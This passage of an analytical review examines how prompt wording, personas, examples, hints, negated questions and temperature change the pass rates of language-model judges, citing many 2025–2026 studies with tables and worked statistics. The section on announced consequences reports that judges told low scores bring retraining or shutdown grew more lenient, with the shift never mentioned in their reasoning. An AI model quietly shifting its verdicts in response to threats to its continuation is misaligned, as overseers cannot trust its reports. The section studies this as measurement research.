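| Phi-4 | 8,192 | 87.17 | 87.26 | 85.90 |
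| Qwen3-14B | 10 | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,192 | 87.93 | 87.75 | 88.01 |

The two large drops are LLaMA-3.1-8B's 10.2 points under the lenient persona and Phi-4-mini's 11.9 points under the strict persona with room to reason. The strongest judges' accuracy hardly changed. *SLMJury*'s headline result is that personas change the top judges' accuracy by at most 0.55 points, but this applies only to the 10-token limit. That figure is the gap between Phi-4's best and worst results across all six personas, and the gap grows to 1.36 points with the longer limit.

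For Qwen3-4B at 10 tokens, the strict persona raised accuracy by 1.5 points and the lenient persona raised it by 2.2. Since opposite instructions both raised accuracy, strictness probably wasn't the cause. Adding any persona may have changed how the model interpreted the task.

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its labels change. In the chatbot example, the two prompts are almost equally accurate, but their pass rates differ by 20 points. Qwen3-14B was wrong on about 10.6% of the items under each persona at the short limit. If its mistakes under two personas had been entirely different, 21% of its labels would have changed. Most of the mistakes were probably the same, but *SLMJury*'s accuracy figures aren't enough to confirm that. The figures do imply that at least 10% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's labels must have differed between the strict and lenient personas at the short limit.

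The personas also conflict with the task, because a judge can't both penalize missing steps and look only at the final answer. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 mostly followed the task prompt, which was correct here because whether an answer is right doesn't depend on how generous the marker is. Their stability is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a prompt whose strict wording is part of the task.

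### Strictness and fine distinctions

People often ask for strictness because they think a lenient judge misses differences in quality. Overton makes this case from a small test in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, an undated post on a University of Idaho site. Four models each classified the sentiment of 400 texts and explained their classifications. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, then rated all the explanations on nine criteria, each with a five-point scale. Overton thought the ratings were too kind and added three lines to the prompt. The first was "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator", and the other two reminded the judge to be a harsh critic and to check its response for harshness.

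Of the 36 average ratings (four models on nine criteria), 33 fell and three stayed the same. The typical fall was small, between 0.15 and 0.25 points depending on the model. This may understate the effect of such wording, because the original prompt already included the instruction that evaluations "should be very critical". Relevance stayed at or very near the maximum of 5, while the coherence rating for GPT-OSS's own explanations fell from 4.86 to 3.63, far more than for the other models.

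Overton prefers the harsh prompt because its ratings are more spread out. But there were no human ratings to compare them with, so the extra spread could reflect real differences in quality or just noise. The drop in GPT-OSS's coherence rating moved it from third place, almost level with the others, to a distant last, and the test doesn't show which ranking is right.

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared a model's scores for research articles with human scores. Gemma 3 27B rated 2,780 health and life science articles from one to four stars, based on their titles and abstracts. The study tried 58 prompts, ten times each. One prompt asked for the lowest plausible score, because language models seem to avoid low scores. This prompt lowered the scores, but they matched the human assessor's ranking of the articles less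 well than the scores from otherwise equivalent prompts did.

That result comes from one prompt, and one person supplied the human scores, but it suggests that asking for low marks can lower them without making them more informative. None of the study's roughly 1.6 million requests, including those that asked for low marks, produced a one-star rating, though the assessor had given one star to about 1% of the articles.

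These two experiments measure scores, which become pass/fail labels only when a cut-off is applied. If the pass mark is 4 out of 5, a score that drops from 5 to 4 is still a pass, but one that drops from 4 to 3 becomes a fail. A small fall in the average score could therefore change the pass rate a lot or not at all.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested whether strict rules hide real differences. Language models acted as judges, comparing two answers and choosing A, B or a tie. Such judges tend to favour answers that display sources, even when the sources add nothing. When two answers had the same content but only one had citations, GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt chose the one with citations in 86% of comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so in about half. With a strict prompt, all three models correctly called every such pair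 a tie.

The researchers then used 100 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a necessary step in the evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The judges saw each pair in both orders, under five increasingly strict prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judges chose the complete answer. Nearly all the other comparisons were ties.

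| Instruction, in brief | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the better answer | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 2. Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks well sourced | 100 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| 3. Ignore citation format, length and polish by themselves | 99 | 91 | 82.5 | 89.5 | 97 |
| 4. Judge correctness first, then use completeness to break ties | 99 | 71.5 | 79 | 90 | 43 |
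| 5. Call it a tie if both final answers are correct and only presentation or supporting detail differs | 2 | 11 | 15 | 25.5 | 52 |

The collapse at step 5 is less alarming than it looks, because the prompt lists "support-chain detail" among the differences that should lead to a tie. A judge that calls these pairs ties is following its instructions, and it may be as good as before at noticing the missing step. Zhao and colleagues treat step 5 as a stress test.

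Step 4 is better evidence of a problem. There, the judge is supposed to break ties by completeness, which would favour the complete answer, yet Claude called 28.5% of the comparisons ties and Gemma 57%. GPT-5.5 did so in only 1%. The pattern also appears in 50 pairs of answers about company finances, where DeepSeek chose the more complete answer in at least 88% of comparisons under the first three prompts and in 46% under the fourth.

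A much less strict prompt might have been enough. In another 100 pairs, the answer with citations was only slightly worse, and the annotators mostly saw a tie. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the worse answer in half of these comparisons, DeepSeek in a quarter and Claude in a tenth. Step 2, which added a single warning about citations, reduced all three rates to zero. The later steps couldn't lower them further, and they left some judges unable to act on real differences.

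Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions by splitting the judging into two requests. The first is to convert both answers into a plain record of their claims, reasoning and missing support, and the second is to compare the records. The judges then chose the complete answer in at least 96.5% of comparisons, but the method cost five to six times as much as a single request. Much of the judging may happen in the first request, since it already produces a list of what is missing.

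### Why the effects range so widely

The clearest reason is how explicit the prompt's instructions are for doubtful or imperfect items. Weng and colleagues tested one part of their lenient wording alone, replacing "must not" with "should avoid". This changed at most 6.1% of labels beyond noise, with no increase for DeepSeek. Switching the full policy changed at least 31% of labels for every judge. The comparison isn't exact, because the full switch started from a stricter policy than the "should avoid" test, but the rules about doubtful cases and about the size of a violation probably account for much of the difference.

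Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they reworded their prompts for Claude on the financial questions. With faithful paraphrases of steps 3 and 4, the share of comparisons in which Claude chose the more complete answer changed by one to three percentage points. A version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced a tie in every comparison. An explicit rule like that leaves little to the judge's discretion, unlike "be harsh", which doesn't specify how harsh to be or about what.

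A reference answer probably reduces the effect of strict or lenient wording, because it makes good and bad answers easier to tell apart, so moving the threshold changes fewer labels. The results for *SLMJury*'s strongest judges fit this explanation, but none of these studies tested the same judge on the same items with and without a reference. A reference also isn't enough if the judge starts marking the effort instead of the answer, as LLaMA-3.1-8B did.

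Ambiguity made little difference to how often Claude Haiku changed its label, at least when ambiguity is measured by disagreement between human labels. The model changed its label on 34% of the ambiguous records and 31% of the clear ones. A record that is clear to people may still be close to the model's threshold, or a policy may be so strict that even minor faults count.

How often the labels change depends heavily on the model, and a more capable model isn't always steadier. Under the same two policies, DeepSeek changed its labels more than twice as often as Claude Haiku. GPT-5.6-sol kept its labels under harmless rewording but changed 59% of them when the policy changed. This is compatible with the stability of the best judges in *SLMJury*, because a good judge should change its labels when the standard changes but not when a persona contradicts the task.

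Work on essay marking also suggests that results for one model may not carry over to another. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, had three models mark 153 undergraduate essays under 27 prompts. They varied the detail of the marking criteria, how the model had to reach its mark, and what it was told about the usual distribution of marks. None of the prompts asked for strict or lenient marking. The closest one gave the usual share of top marks and included a warning that language models bunch their marks around the average.

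For Gemini 3 Flash, the detail of the criteria explained 57% of the variation in error between prompts. For GPT-5.4, the method of reaching the mark explained the most, 35%. Information about the distribution had a statistically significant effect only for Claude Opus 4.6, where it explained 24%. These percentages are imprecise because they come from 27 prompts per model. They also describe errors in marks on a percentage scale, so they don't directly measure pass rates. The differences between models are still a reason to test a strict prompt on the model that will use it.

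The chatbot company's prompts resemble Weng and colleagues' policies more than *SLMJury*'s personas. They state what an answer must contain and what to do in doubt, so a difference of 20 points is plausible and would even be small compared with the effect of those policies. The help page should limit the effect, though the model can't tell from it whether a missing detail matters. To find out which part of the wording is responsible, the company can vary the parts separately, as Corsi and colleagues did. Testing two versions each of the word "strictly", the required content and the rule for doubtful cases would take eight prompts and produce 8,000 labels.

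## Wording that makes a model stricter without asking for it

A prompt can make a model stricter or more lenient without mentioning strictness. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of language models as annotators for social science, had the model Mistral label texts by their stance on abortion. The correct share of "against" labels was 67.5%, but Mistral gave that label to 37.1% of the texts when the prompt stressed safety and 53.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Neither prompt asked for more or fewer "against" labels.

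A change of wording can also alter many labels and leave the pass rate where it was, because

change in pass rate = share of items going from fail to pass − share going from pass to fail

while the share of flips is the sum of the same two numbers. When the chatbot company moves from its strict prompt to its relaxed one, 21% of the answers go from fail to pass and 1% go the other way, so 22% flip and the pass rate rises by 20 points. If 11% had gone each way, just as many labels would have flipped, but the pass rate would still be 50%. The labels would only have scattered.

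### Longer instructions

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a minimal prompt, a short one with four examples, and a long one with 14 examples, a list of principles and a step-by-step procedure. They ran each prompt on 10 models at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 judges. Every judge marked the same 600 question-answer pairs, and accuracy averaged 96.5%.

The reported "leniency" fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the long one. Leniency here means the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. These judges made few errors, so the 29-point drop does not mean that the pass rate fell by 29 points. The table converts the reported percentages into counts, out of 12,000 verdicts per prompt.

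| Prompt | Errors | False passes | False fails | Leniency | Pass rate minus reference pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 406 | 330 | 76 | 81.3% | +2.1 points |
| Short | 386 | 283 | 103 | 73.3% | +1.5 points |
| Long | 475 | 249 | 226 | 52.4% | +0.2 points |

The pass rate fell by only about two points between the minimal and the long prompt. Most of the drop in leniency came from false fails, which tripled, while false passes fell by a quarter.

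Changes in leniency can also be misleading for individual models. For gpt-oss 120b, leniency fell by 50 points while the pass rate fell by only 2.3 points. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, leniency fell by less than one point because nearly all of the model's errors were false passes under every prompt, and the pass rate fell by 1.1 points.

Switching from the minimal to the long prompt made all ten models slightly stricter. It changed 2.5% of labels from pass to fail and 0.6% from fail to pass, and the models' pass rates fell by 0.2 to 4.0 points. By contrast, changing the reasoning effort flipped 2.0% of labels but moved the pass rate by only about 0.1 points, because the flips went almost equally in both directions.

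The shift would probably be larger on harder material. All 60 judges agreed on most of the items, so no prompt changed the labels on those. On the 47 items that divided the judges most, the long prompt lowered the pass rate by about 10 points.

The accuracy and leniency figures depend on reference labels that came mostly from the judges. For 553 of the 600 items, at least 90% of the 60 judges agreed, and their verdict became the reference label. The researchers labeled the other 47 by hand. A mistake that nearly all the judges shared would therefore count as a correct answer. This doesn't affect the change in the pass rate, which is calculated without reference labels.

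Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that detailed prompts make judges stricter, but their long prompt also contains stricter rules. Those rules require the judge to fail any response with a missing sub-answer, and to check that the reasoning is sound even when the final answer matches. A judge that follows them will fail some answers that judges with the other prompts would pass. Two-thirds of the judges behind the consensus had one of those other prompts, so some of these fails will count as errors.

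A test of length alone would keep the minimal prompt's standard and add only text irrelevant to the verdict. Weng and colleagues' test with version numbers and review dates came close to this, and the judges became slightly stricter. Length may therefore have some effect, but the stricter rules seem more likely to have caused most of the shift.

### Examples and earlier verdicts

The 14 examples are another possible cause, because a judge may copy the balance of verdicts in its examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) measured this on two samples, each of 200 answers to questions about videos. When a quarter or half of the examples had the verdict "yes", the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human consensus. When three-quarters did, the judge accepted 86% of the answers in one sample (29.5 points above the consensus) and 83% in the other (19.5 points above).

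Mostly positive examples made the judge more lenient, but mostly negative ones didn't make it stricter. Sets with more than three-quarters "no" examples might still do so, but the study didn't test them. The kind of question in the examples could also have mattered, but sets with a single "yes" example also produced more acceptances than sets with a single "no" example, by about 5 points on one of the datasets. A team that compares a prompt with examples to one without should therefore try several sets with different shares of passes.

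Earlier verdicts in the same conversation can act like examples. *AMEL* (2026) found that a history of "no" verdicts pushed later ones towards "no", and a history of "yes" verdicts pushed them towards "yes" about half as strongly. A history with equal numbers of both also pushed later verdicts towards "no", almost as strongly as a history of only "no" verdicts. *AMEL* speculates that any earlier evaluation may put the model in a more critical mode. Judging each item in a new conversation avoids the problem.

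### Asking whether a property is present or absent

"Is this text toxic?" and "Is this text non-toxic?" should get opposite answers. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on such pairs of questions. The judges decided whether an answer was truthful, whether a response gave usable help with a prohibited goal (a successful "jailbreak"), whether a text was toxic, and whether a sentence was grammatical. The jailbreak task had 300 items, and the others had 1,000 each.

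A judge contradicts itself if it answers "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. On average, the 14 judges contradicted themselves on about 25% of the items in the truthfulness and jailbreak tasks, 18% in the toxicity task and 17% in the grammar task. Small models account for much of this. The table shows the contradiction rate for eight of the judges.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Gap between the questions |
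|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 | +4.4 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | +4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | −36.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | +4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | −2.8 |

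The last column shows how many percentage points more often a judge finds the property when the question is positive ("toxic") than when it is negative ("non-toxic"), with all four tasks combined. This equals the share of cases where the judge answers "yes" to both questions minus the share where it answers "no" to both. Hwang and colleagues report half this figure, as a lean towards "yes".

All four LLaMA models leaned towards "yes" and all four OpenAI models towards "no", while the Qwen models were mixed. Based on the reported figures, GPT-5 answered "no" both times on about 3.7% of all items and "yes" both times on 1.0%, so most of its contradictions were towards "no". The smallest judge, LLaMA 3.2 1B, contradicted itself on most items, but its gap was only 0.4 points. Its labels showed little lean overall, although it may have leaned in opposite directions on different tasks.

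Whether "Is this answer acceptable?" is stricter than "Is this answer unacceptable?" depends on the model. If the company's judge behaved like GPT-5, the first question would give a pass rate about three points lower than the second. If it behaved like LLaMA 3.3 70B, the first question would give a pass rate about five points higher.

Random variation explains little of this, at least for GPT-5-mini, the only judge that Hwang and colleagues ran repeatedly. Its labels differed across three runs of the same prompt for 0.8% of items, compared with an average of 5.7% between the two questions. The written reasons can also contradict each other. GPT-5 wrote that one response about a violent video game gave usable guidance because it listed specific design elements, but also that the response avoided giving such guidance because it was only a general description.

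The four tasks are hard to compare because they don't all use the same kind of negation. Their negative questions use "not truthful", "non-toxic", "incorrect" and, for jailbreaks, "avoid", which may not be equivalent. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that a question like "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree, and it uses "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" to keep its questions more symmetrical.

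Every prompt also listed "Yes" before "No", so a judge that tends to answer "yes" may just favour the first option. A better control would use one form of negation throughout, swap the order of the options and repeat the test with neutral labels such as A and B. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) crosses factors in this way to separate the effect of an option's position from that of the answer word and the verdict attached to it.

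The experiment did keep the judge's role constant. Both versions of the jailbreak prompts begin "You are a strict safety evaluator", so the word "strict" can't explain the difference between them.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will lead to

Telling a judge model what depends on its verdict might make it more careful or more forgiving. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The baseline system prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." Three other versions each added a note headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" that gave one consequence of the scores: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

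The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest drop the researchers highlight was for DeepSeek-R1-32B on subtly harmful responses. With the note about deployment to millions of users, it flagged 23.3% of them as unsafe, down from 33.1%. The researchers had expected that note to make judges stricter.

The average effect is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the share of responses flagged as unsafe fell by an average of 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points over two sets of safety prompts, HarmBench and WildGuard. In the detailed results for the same two sets, the average fall is only 1.2 to 2.2 points, and most of that comes from HarmBench. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the three judges and four types of response.

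| Announced consequence | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining after low scores | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Shutdown after low scores | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Wide deployment after high scores | −2.8 | +0.4 |

Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient. The detailed results contain 46 falls, 16 rises and 10 comparisons with no change. On HarmBench the pass rate clearly moved in one direction, with 30 falls and three rises. WildGuard had 16 falls and 13 rises, which looks more like scatter. On a third set, of general questions, DeepSeek-V3 flagged flawed answers less often under all three notes but flagged refusals more often.

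The HarmBench results for Qwen2.5-72B are consistent with a higher threshold for flagging responses as harmful. With the retraining note, the model flagged 94.7% of overtly harmful responses instead of 96.0%, 32.7% of subtly harmful ones instead of 38.7%, and 7.3% of harmless ones instead of 10.0%.

It is less clear that the consequences caused this, because the baseline had no note. The three notes announced quite different consequences, yet all made the judges more lenient on HarmBench, so perhaps any official-sounding paragraph would have done the same. The experiment lacked a control note with the same heading, length and mention of a safety evaluation but no consequence, such as one saying that the results will be archived.

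The experiment also needed repeated runs of the baseline, particularly for DeepSeek-R1, which ran with some randomness. DeepSeek-R1's results on WildGuard cover only 129 to 140 of the 150 responses of each type, depending on the note. A small shift in these results could come from different responses dropping out, so a comparison should use only items that have a verdict under both prompts.

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for words about consequences such as retraining, shutdown and deployment, and found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgments. They take this as a sign that the model acts on the consequences without acknowledging them. But we would expect this result just as much if the model were reacting to the presence of a note and not to its content. In either case, a team can't rely on the judge's reasoning to find out whether a note has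 changed its threshold.

### Hints that the agent did well or badly

People who set up a judge often tell it what they already know about an item, such as a colleague's first impression. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how much a false hint affects a judge that can check the facts itself, in *Grounded but Not Immune*. Four judges assessed the work of AI agents on about 980 tasks. The judges could run code, query databases or search the web to see whether the agent had succeeded, and automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts.

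Each judge assessed a task three times without a hint, and its majority verdict counted as its answer. It then assessed the task three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts, 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's, 24% of Qwen3-235B's and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

Hints of failure usually swayed the judges more than hints of success. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that each kind of note overturned, with results from all four judges combined.

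| Type of task (dataset) | Note says the agent failed | Note says it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Databases (AJ-Bench Postgres) | 61 | 34 |
| Files (AJ-Bench Filesystem) | 50 | 18 |
| Web research (AJ-Bench Deep Search) | 53 | 14 |
| Command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 28 | 5 |
| Software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 21 | 36 |

SWE-Bench Verified is the exception. Brown and colleagues suspect that the passing tests the agent leaves behind make it harder for wording to make a judge give a fail, and that the judges may have been trained on parts of this well-known benchmark.

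The hints push labels towards the result they suggest, but their effect on the pass rate depends on how a team uses them. If every item carries the same hint, the pass rate moves in that direction. Suppose the company attached a note about failure to all 1,000 chatbot answers, and the relaxed prompt's 570 correct passes flipped at the 28% rate seen on Terminal-Bench. About 160 good answers would fail, and the pass rate would drop from 70% to 54% or lower, provided no fails became passes.

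If the hints vary from item to item, the changes they cause can cancel out. In the experiment, each hint contradicted the judge's original verdict, whether or not that verdict was correct. The hints turned 78 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts into errors and 81 of its errors into correct verdicts, so its accuracy barely changed. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four models without hints, at 76.3%, but fell to 62.3% with them.

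In many cases, the judge had already checked the facts before it deferred to the expert's false opinion. In one database task, it confirmed that all 200 records had been copied correctly, then failed the agent and wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Three people classified 97 of the overturned verdicts on task success, and by majority they put 73% in this category, where the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. Deferring is reasonable when the facts are hard to check, because an expert's confident opinion is normally good evidence and the judge can't tell that this one is false.

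A much weaker hint still overturned 11% of correct verdicts, averaged over judges and datasets. It began "I only skimmed this quickly" and suggested that the judge's verdict might be wrong. Some of those reversals could be chance, because taking the majority of three runs reduces random flips but doesn't eliminate them. Another three runs without any hint would show how many random flips remain.

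Brown and colleagues used a more careful control in a separate test, where Sonnet 4.6 marked which types of error appeared in a failed attempt. A note with a named source but no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length, so the influence of the notes came mainly from their claims. Sonnet added 46% to 65% of the error types it hadn't already marked when the note included a claim that the errors were present, compared with 22% to 24% when the note included only a request to check for them. The note also had more influence if it came from a domain expert than from another language model, if it used "definitely" instead of "possibly", and if it appeared in the system prompt instead of the middle of the agent's record. A fair control has to match all of these and leave out only the claim.

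Telling the judge to ignore earlier opinions helps it keep correct verdicts but also makes it less likely to fix wrong ones. When one added line warned Sonnet that any previous review might be unreliable, the share of correct verdicts that hints overturned fell from 18% to 5%, and the share of wrong verdicts that hints corrected fell from 30% to 12%. If the company has no reason to trust a hint, leaving it out of the prompt is simpler.

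## Repeating a prompt and rewording it: two kinds of consistency

The chatbot company ran its strict and relaxed prompts once each, and 220 of the 1,000 answers got different labels. Some of those answers might also have got different labels from two runs of the same prompt. *Run-to-run consistency* is how often a judge gives the same label when it gets the same prompt and item again. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much the labels change when only the prompt changes.

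A judge can have one kind of consistency without the other. For example, two judges might each pass a certain answer half the time overall. The first has a 50% chance of passing it under any wording, while the second always passes it under half of the possible wordings and always fails it under the rest. Repeating a single prompt would reveal the first judge's randomness but not the second judge's sensitivity to wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar contrast and works out how to measure the two effects separately.

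### Splitting the disagreement

Suppose an item passes with probability p₁ under the first prompt, p₂ under the second, and so on, and let p be the average of these probabilities. If we label the item twice, drawing a prompt at random each time (possibly the same one), each label is a pass with probability p, so the two labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

If both calls use prompt k, that chance is 2pₖ(1 − pₖ). The average of pₖ² equals p² plus the variance of the pass probabilities between prompts, V. Averaging 2pₖ(1 − pₖ) over the prompts therefore gives 2p − 2(p² + V), which rearranges to

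2p(1 − p) = average of 2pₖ(1 − pₖ) + 2V

The left side is the total disagreement. The first term on the right is the disagreement within a prompt, which comes from randomness. The second is the disagreement that comes from the choice of prompt.

An answer might pass with probability 0.1 under the strict prompt and 0.9 under the relaxed one. Its average pass probability is then 0.5, so the total disagreement is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Two calls with the same prompt disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Each prompt's pass probability is 0.4 from the average, so the variance V is 0.4² = 0.16 and 2V = 0.32. The total of 0.50 is therefore made up of 0.18 from randomness and 0.32 from the difference between the prompts.

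Studies usually compare two prompts directly. On this answer, one strict call and one relaxed call disagree with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Subtracting the 0.18 disagreement from repeating the same prompt leaves an excess of 0.64. This is twice the earlier excess, because two randomly drawn prompts would be the same half the time. In a direct comparison, the excess always equals the square of the difference between the two prompts' pass probabilities, here 0.8².

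Squaring makes small differences much smaller. If every answer passed with probability 0.4 under one prompt and 0.6 under the other, the pass rate would rise by 20 points, but the two prompts would disagree only 4 percentage points more often than two runs of the same prompt. So if the judge is very random, the pass rate can change a lot even when rewording the prompt flips only slightly more labels than repeating it.

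The company can measure how much of the disagreement comes from the wording by running each prompt twice, for 4,000 labels in all. If the two strict runs disagreed on 4% of the answers and the two relaxed runs on 6%, the average would be 5%, and about 17 of the 22 percentage points of disagreement between the prompts would come from the wording.

Even without repeats, the company can rule out randomness as the cause of the 20-point difference. If the prompts were interchangeable, the 220 flips would split about evenly between the two directions, and the numbers of passes would typically differ by about √220 ≈ 15, but they differ by 200. The company can't tell which answers flipped because of the wording, though. The 10 answers that passed only under the strict prompt could all be random flips.

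### Why a few repeats exaggerate the effect of wording

If an answer passes with probability 0.5 under each of ten equivalent prompts, wording has no effect on its chance of passing. A team that runs each prompt once might still get six passes and four fails, and conclude that six of the wordings favour a pass. With two runs per prompt, the answer would pass both times under some prompts and fail both times under others, so the wordings would still seem to differ.

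With K prompts, R runs of each and an average disagreement W within a prompt, the apparent value of 2V is too high by an average of

(K − 1)W / (KR)

In this example W is 0.5, so the error is 0.45 with one run per prompt, 0.225 with two runs and about 0.11 with four. Feng and colleagues' formula has an extra 2 in the denominator because their judges choose between two answers and each prompt shows the answers in both orders.

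The error arises because the usual calculation implicitly compares each call with itself as well as with the other calls. A call always agrees with itself, so the judge looks more consistent within a prompt than it is, and some of the randomness between calls is wrongly attributed to wording. Feng and colleagues count only agreement between different calls, which removes the error on average. Their method requires at least two calls per prompt, and by chance it can give a slightly negative estimate when the true effect is near zero.

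One test of the correction used identical prompts treated as if they were different, so the true sensitivity to wording was zero. With two runs of each prompt, the estimate for a Qwen model was 0.041 before the correction and −0.005 after it. In a comparison on 50 items, with six prompts and four runs, Qwen3.6 seemed more sensitive to wording than Gemma-3 before the correction (0.025 against 0.019) and much less sensitive after it (0.005 against 0.018). Qwen's pass/fail labels were more random, and this randomness had inflated its apparent sensitivity more. The reversal is clear for these 50 items, but it may not hold for others, because the interval that accounts for the choice of items just includes zero.

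### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature is the usual way to get a judge to give the same verdict when a prompt is repeated. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 judge models, cites earlier tests in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models repeatedly choose the better of two good answers to each of 29 questions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of runs that went against the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suspects that the remaining variation comes from rounding differences and how providers batch requests. The order of the answers also varied between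 runs, so some of the reversals may be due to the answers' positions.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with identical inputs at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict all ten times for 40 pairs. For the other ten pairs, two randomly chosen runs disagreed about a third of the time. The disagreement rate across all 50 pairs was 6.4%.

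Lowering the temperature may also do little if the inconsistency has another cause. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested two Qwen3 models at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Its score for how unstable a judge's comparisons of paired answers are barely changed. For the smaller model, the score stayed between 0.12 and 0.13 on easy pairs and at about 0.38 on hard ones.

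Labels that repeat across runs aren't necessarily more accurate. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), three models labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles. Across three identical runs, Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like kappa, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. Switching off random sampling made the labels repeatable, but it slightly lowered the average of sensitivity and specificity compared with a typical single run. A majority vote over the three runs had the highest average for every model. Llama's average was 58.4% without sampling, 59.1% for a typical single run and 61.4% for the vote.

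Feng and colleagues found that a lower temperature can even make a judge's verdicts depend more on the wording. They had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 pairs of answers using 48 equivalent prompts, with four calls for each prompt and answer order. The table splits the disagreement at each of two temperatures, using the same scale as the 0.50 in the worked example.

| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
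|---|---|---|
| Randomness between identical calls | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording, corrected | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Wording, uncorrected | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Order of the two answers | 0.055 | 0.178 |

The calls became almost perfectly repeatable, while the corrected effect of wording rose nearly fivefold. The uncorrected estimate doesn't show this increase, because the error from randomness shrank by as much as the real effect grew. The effect of wording also rose by 0.014 for Gemma4-31B, and it rose for both models on 320 new items with 24 new prompts.

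A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer passes with probability 0.6 under one prompt and 0.4 under another at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature moves each probability towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. At temperature 0.2 they become about 0.88 and 0.12, and as the temperature approaches 0 they approach 1 and 0. The total disagreement stays at 0.50, but the part due to wording grows from 0.02 to 0.29 and then to 0.50. The prompts already favoured different labels at temperature 1, but randomness hid the difference. If a pass were more likely than a fail under both prompts, lowering the temperature would make their labels agree.

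A team that labels each item once still benefits from temperature 0, because fewer labels change when it rewords the prompt. Single calls under different prompts agreed 71% of the time at temperature 0, compared with 57% at temperature 1. But at temperature 0 the team can't find borderline items by rerunning the same prompt, since those items get the same label each time.

### Steady labels and an unsteady pass rate

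In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had models check whether the output of two human-resources applications followed instructions. Their yes/no verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time across repeated runs, for both objective and subjective instructions, but the reasons they gave were much less stable. When an instruction involved counting words, the most common justification appeared in as few as 19% of the runs, mainly because the stated counts differed. Getting the same verdict on every run is therefore weak evidence that the model has measured anything.

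The verdicts may also change when the form of the task changes slightly. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions and basic instructions the same but varied whether the model labelled both properties together (in either order) or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. These variations gave 12 designs, and they ran each model on each design three times at temperature 1.

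The median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same design, 0.76 between designs, and 0.54 between the models and the majority of the human labellers. The order was the same for every model. The comparison between designs used each model's most common label over three runs. This should have removed some of the randomness, so randomness is unlikely to explain the drop from 0.91 to 0.76.

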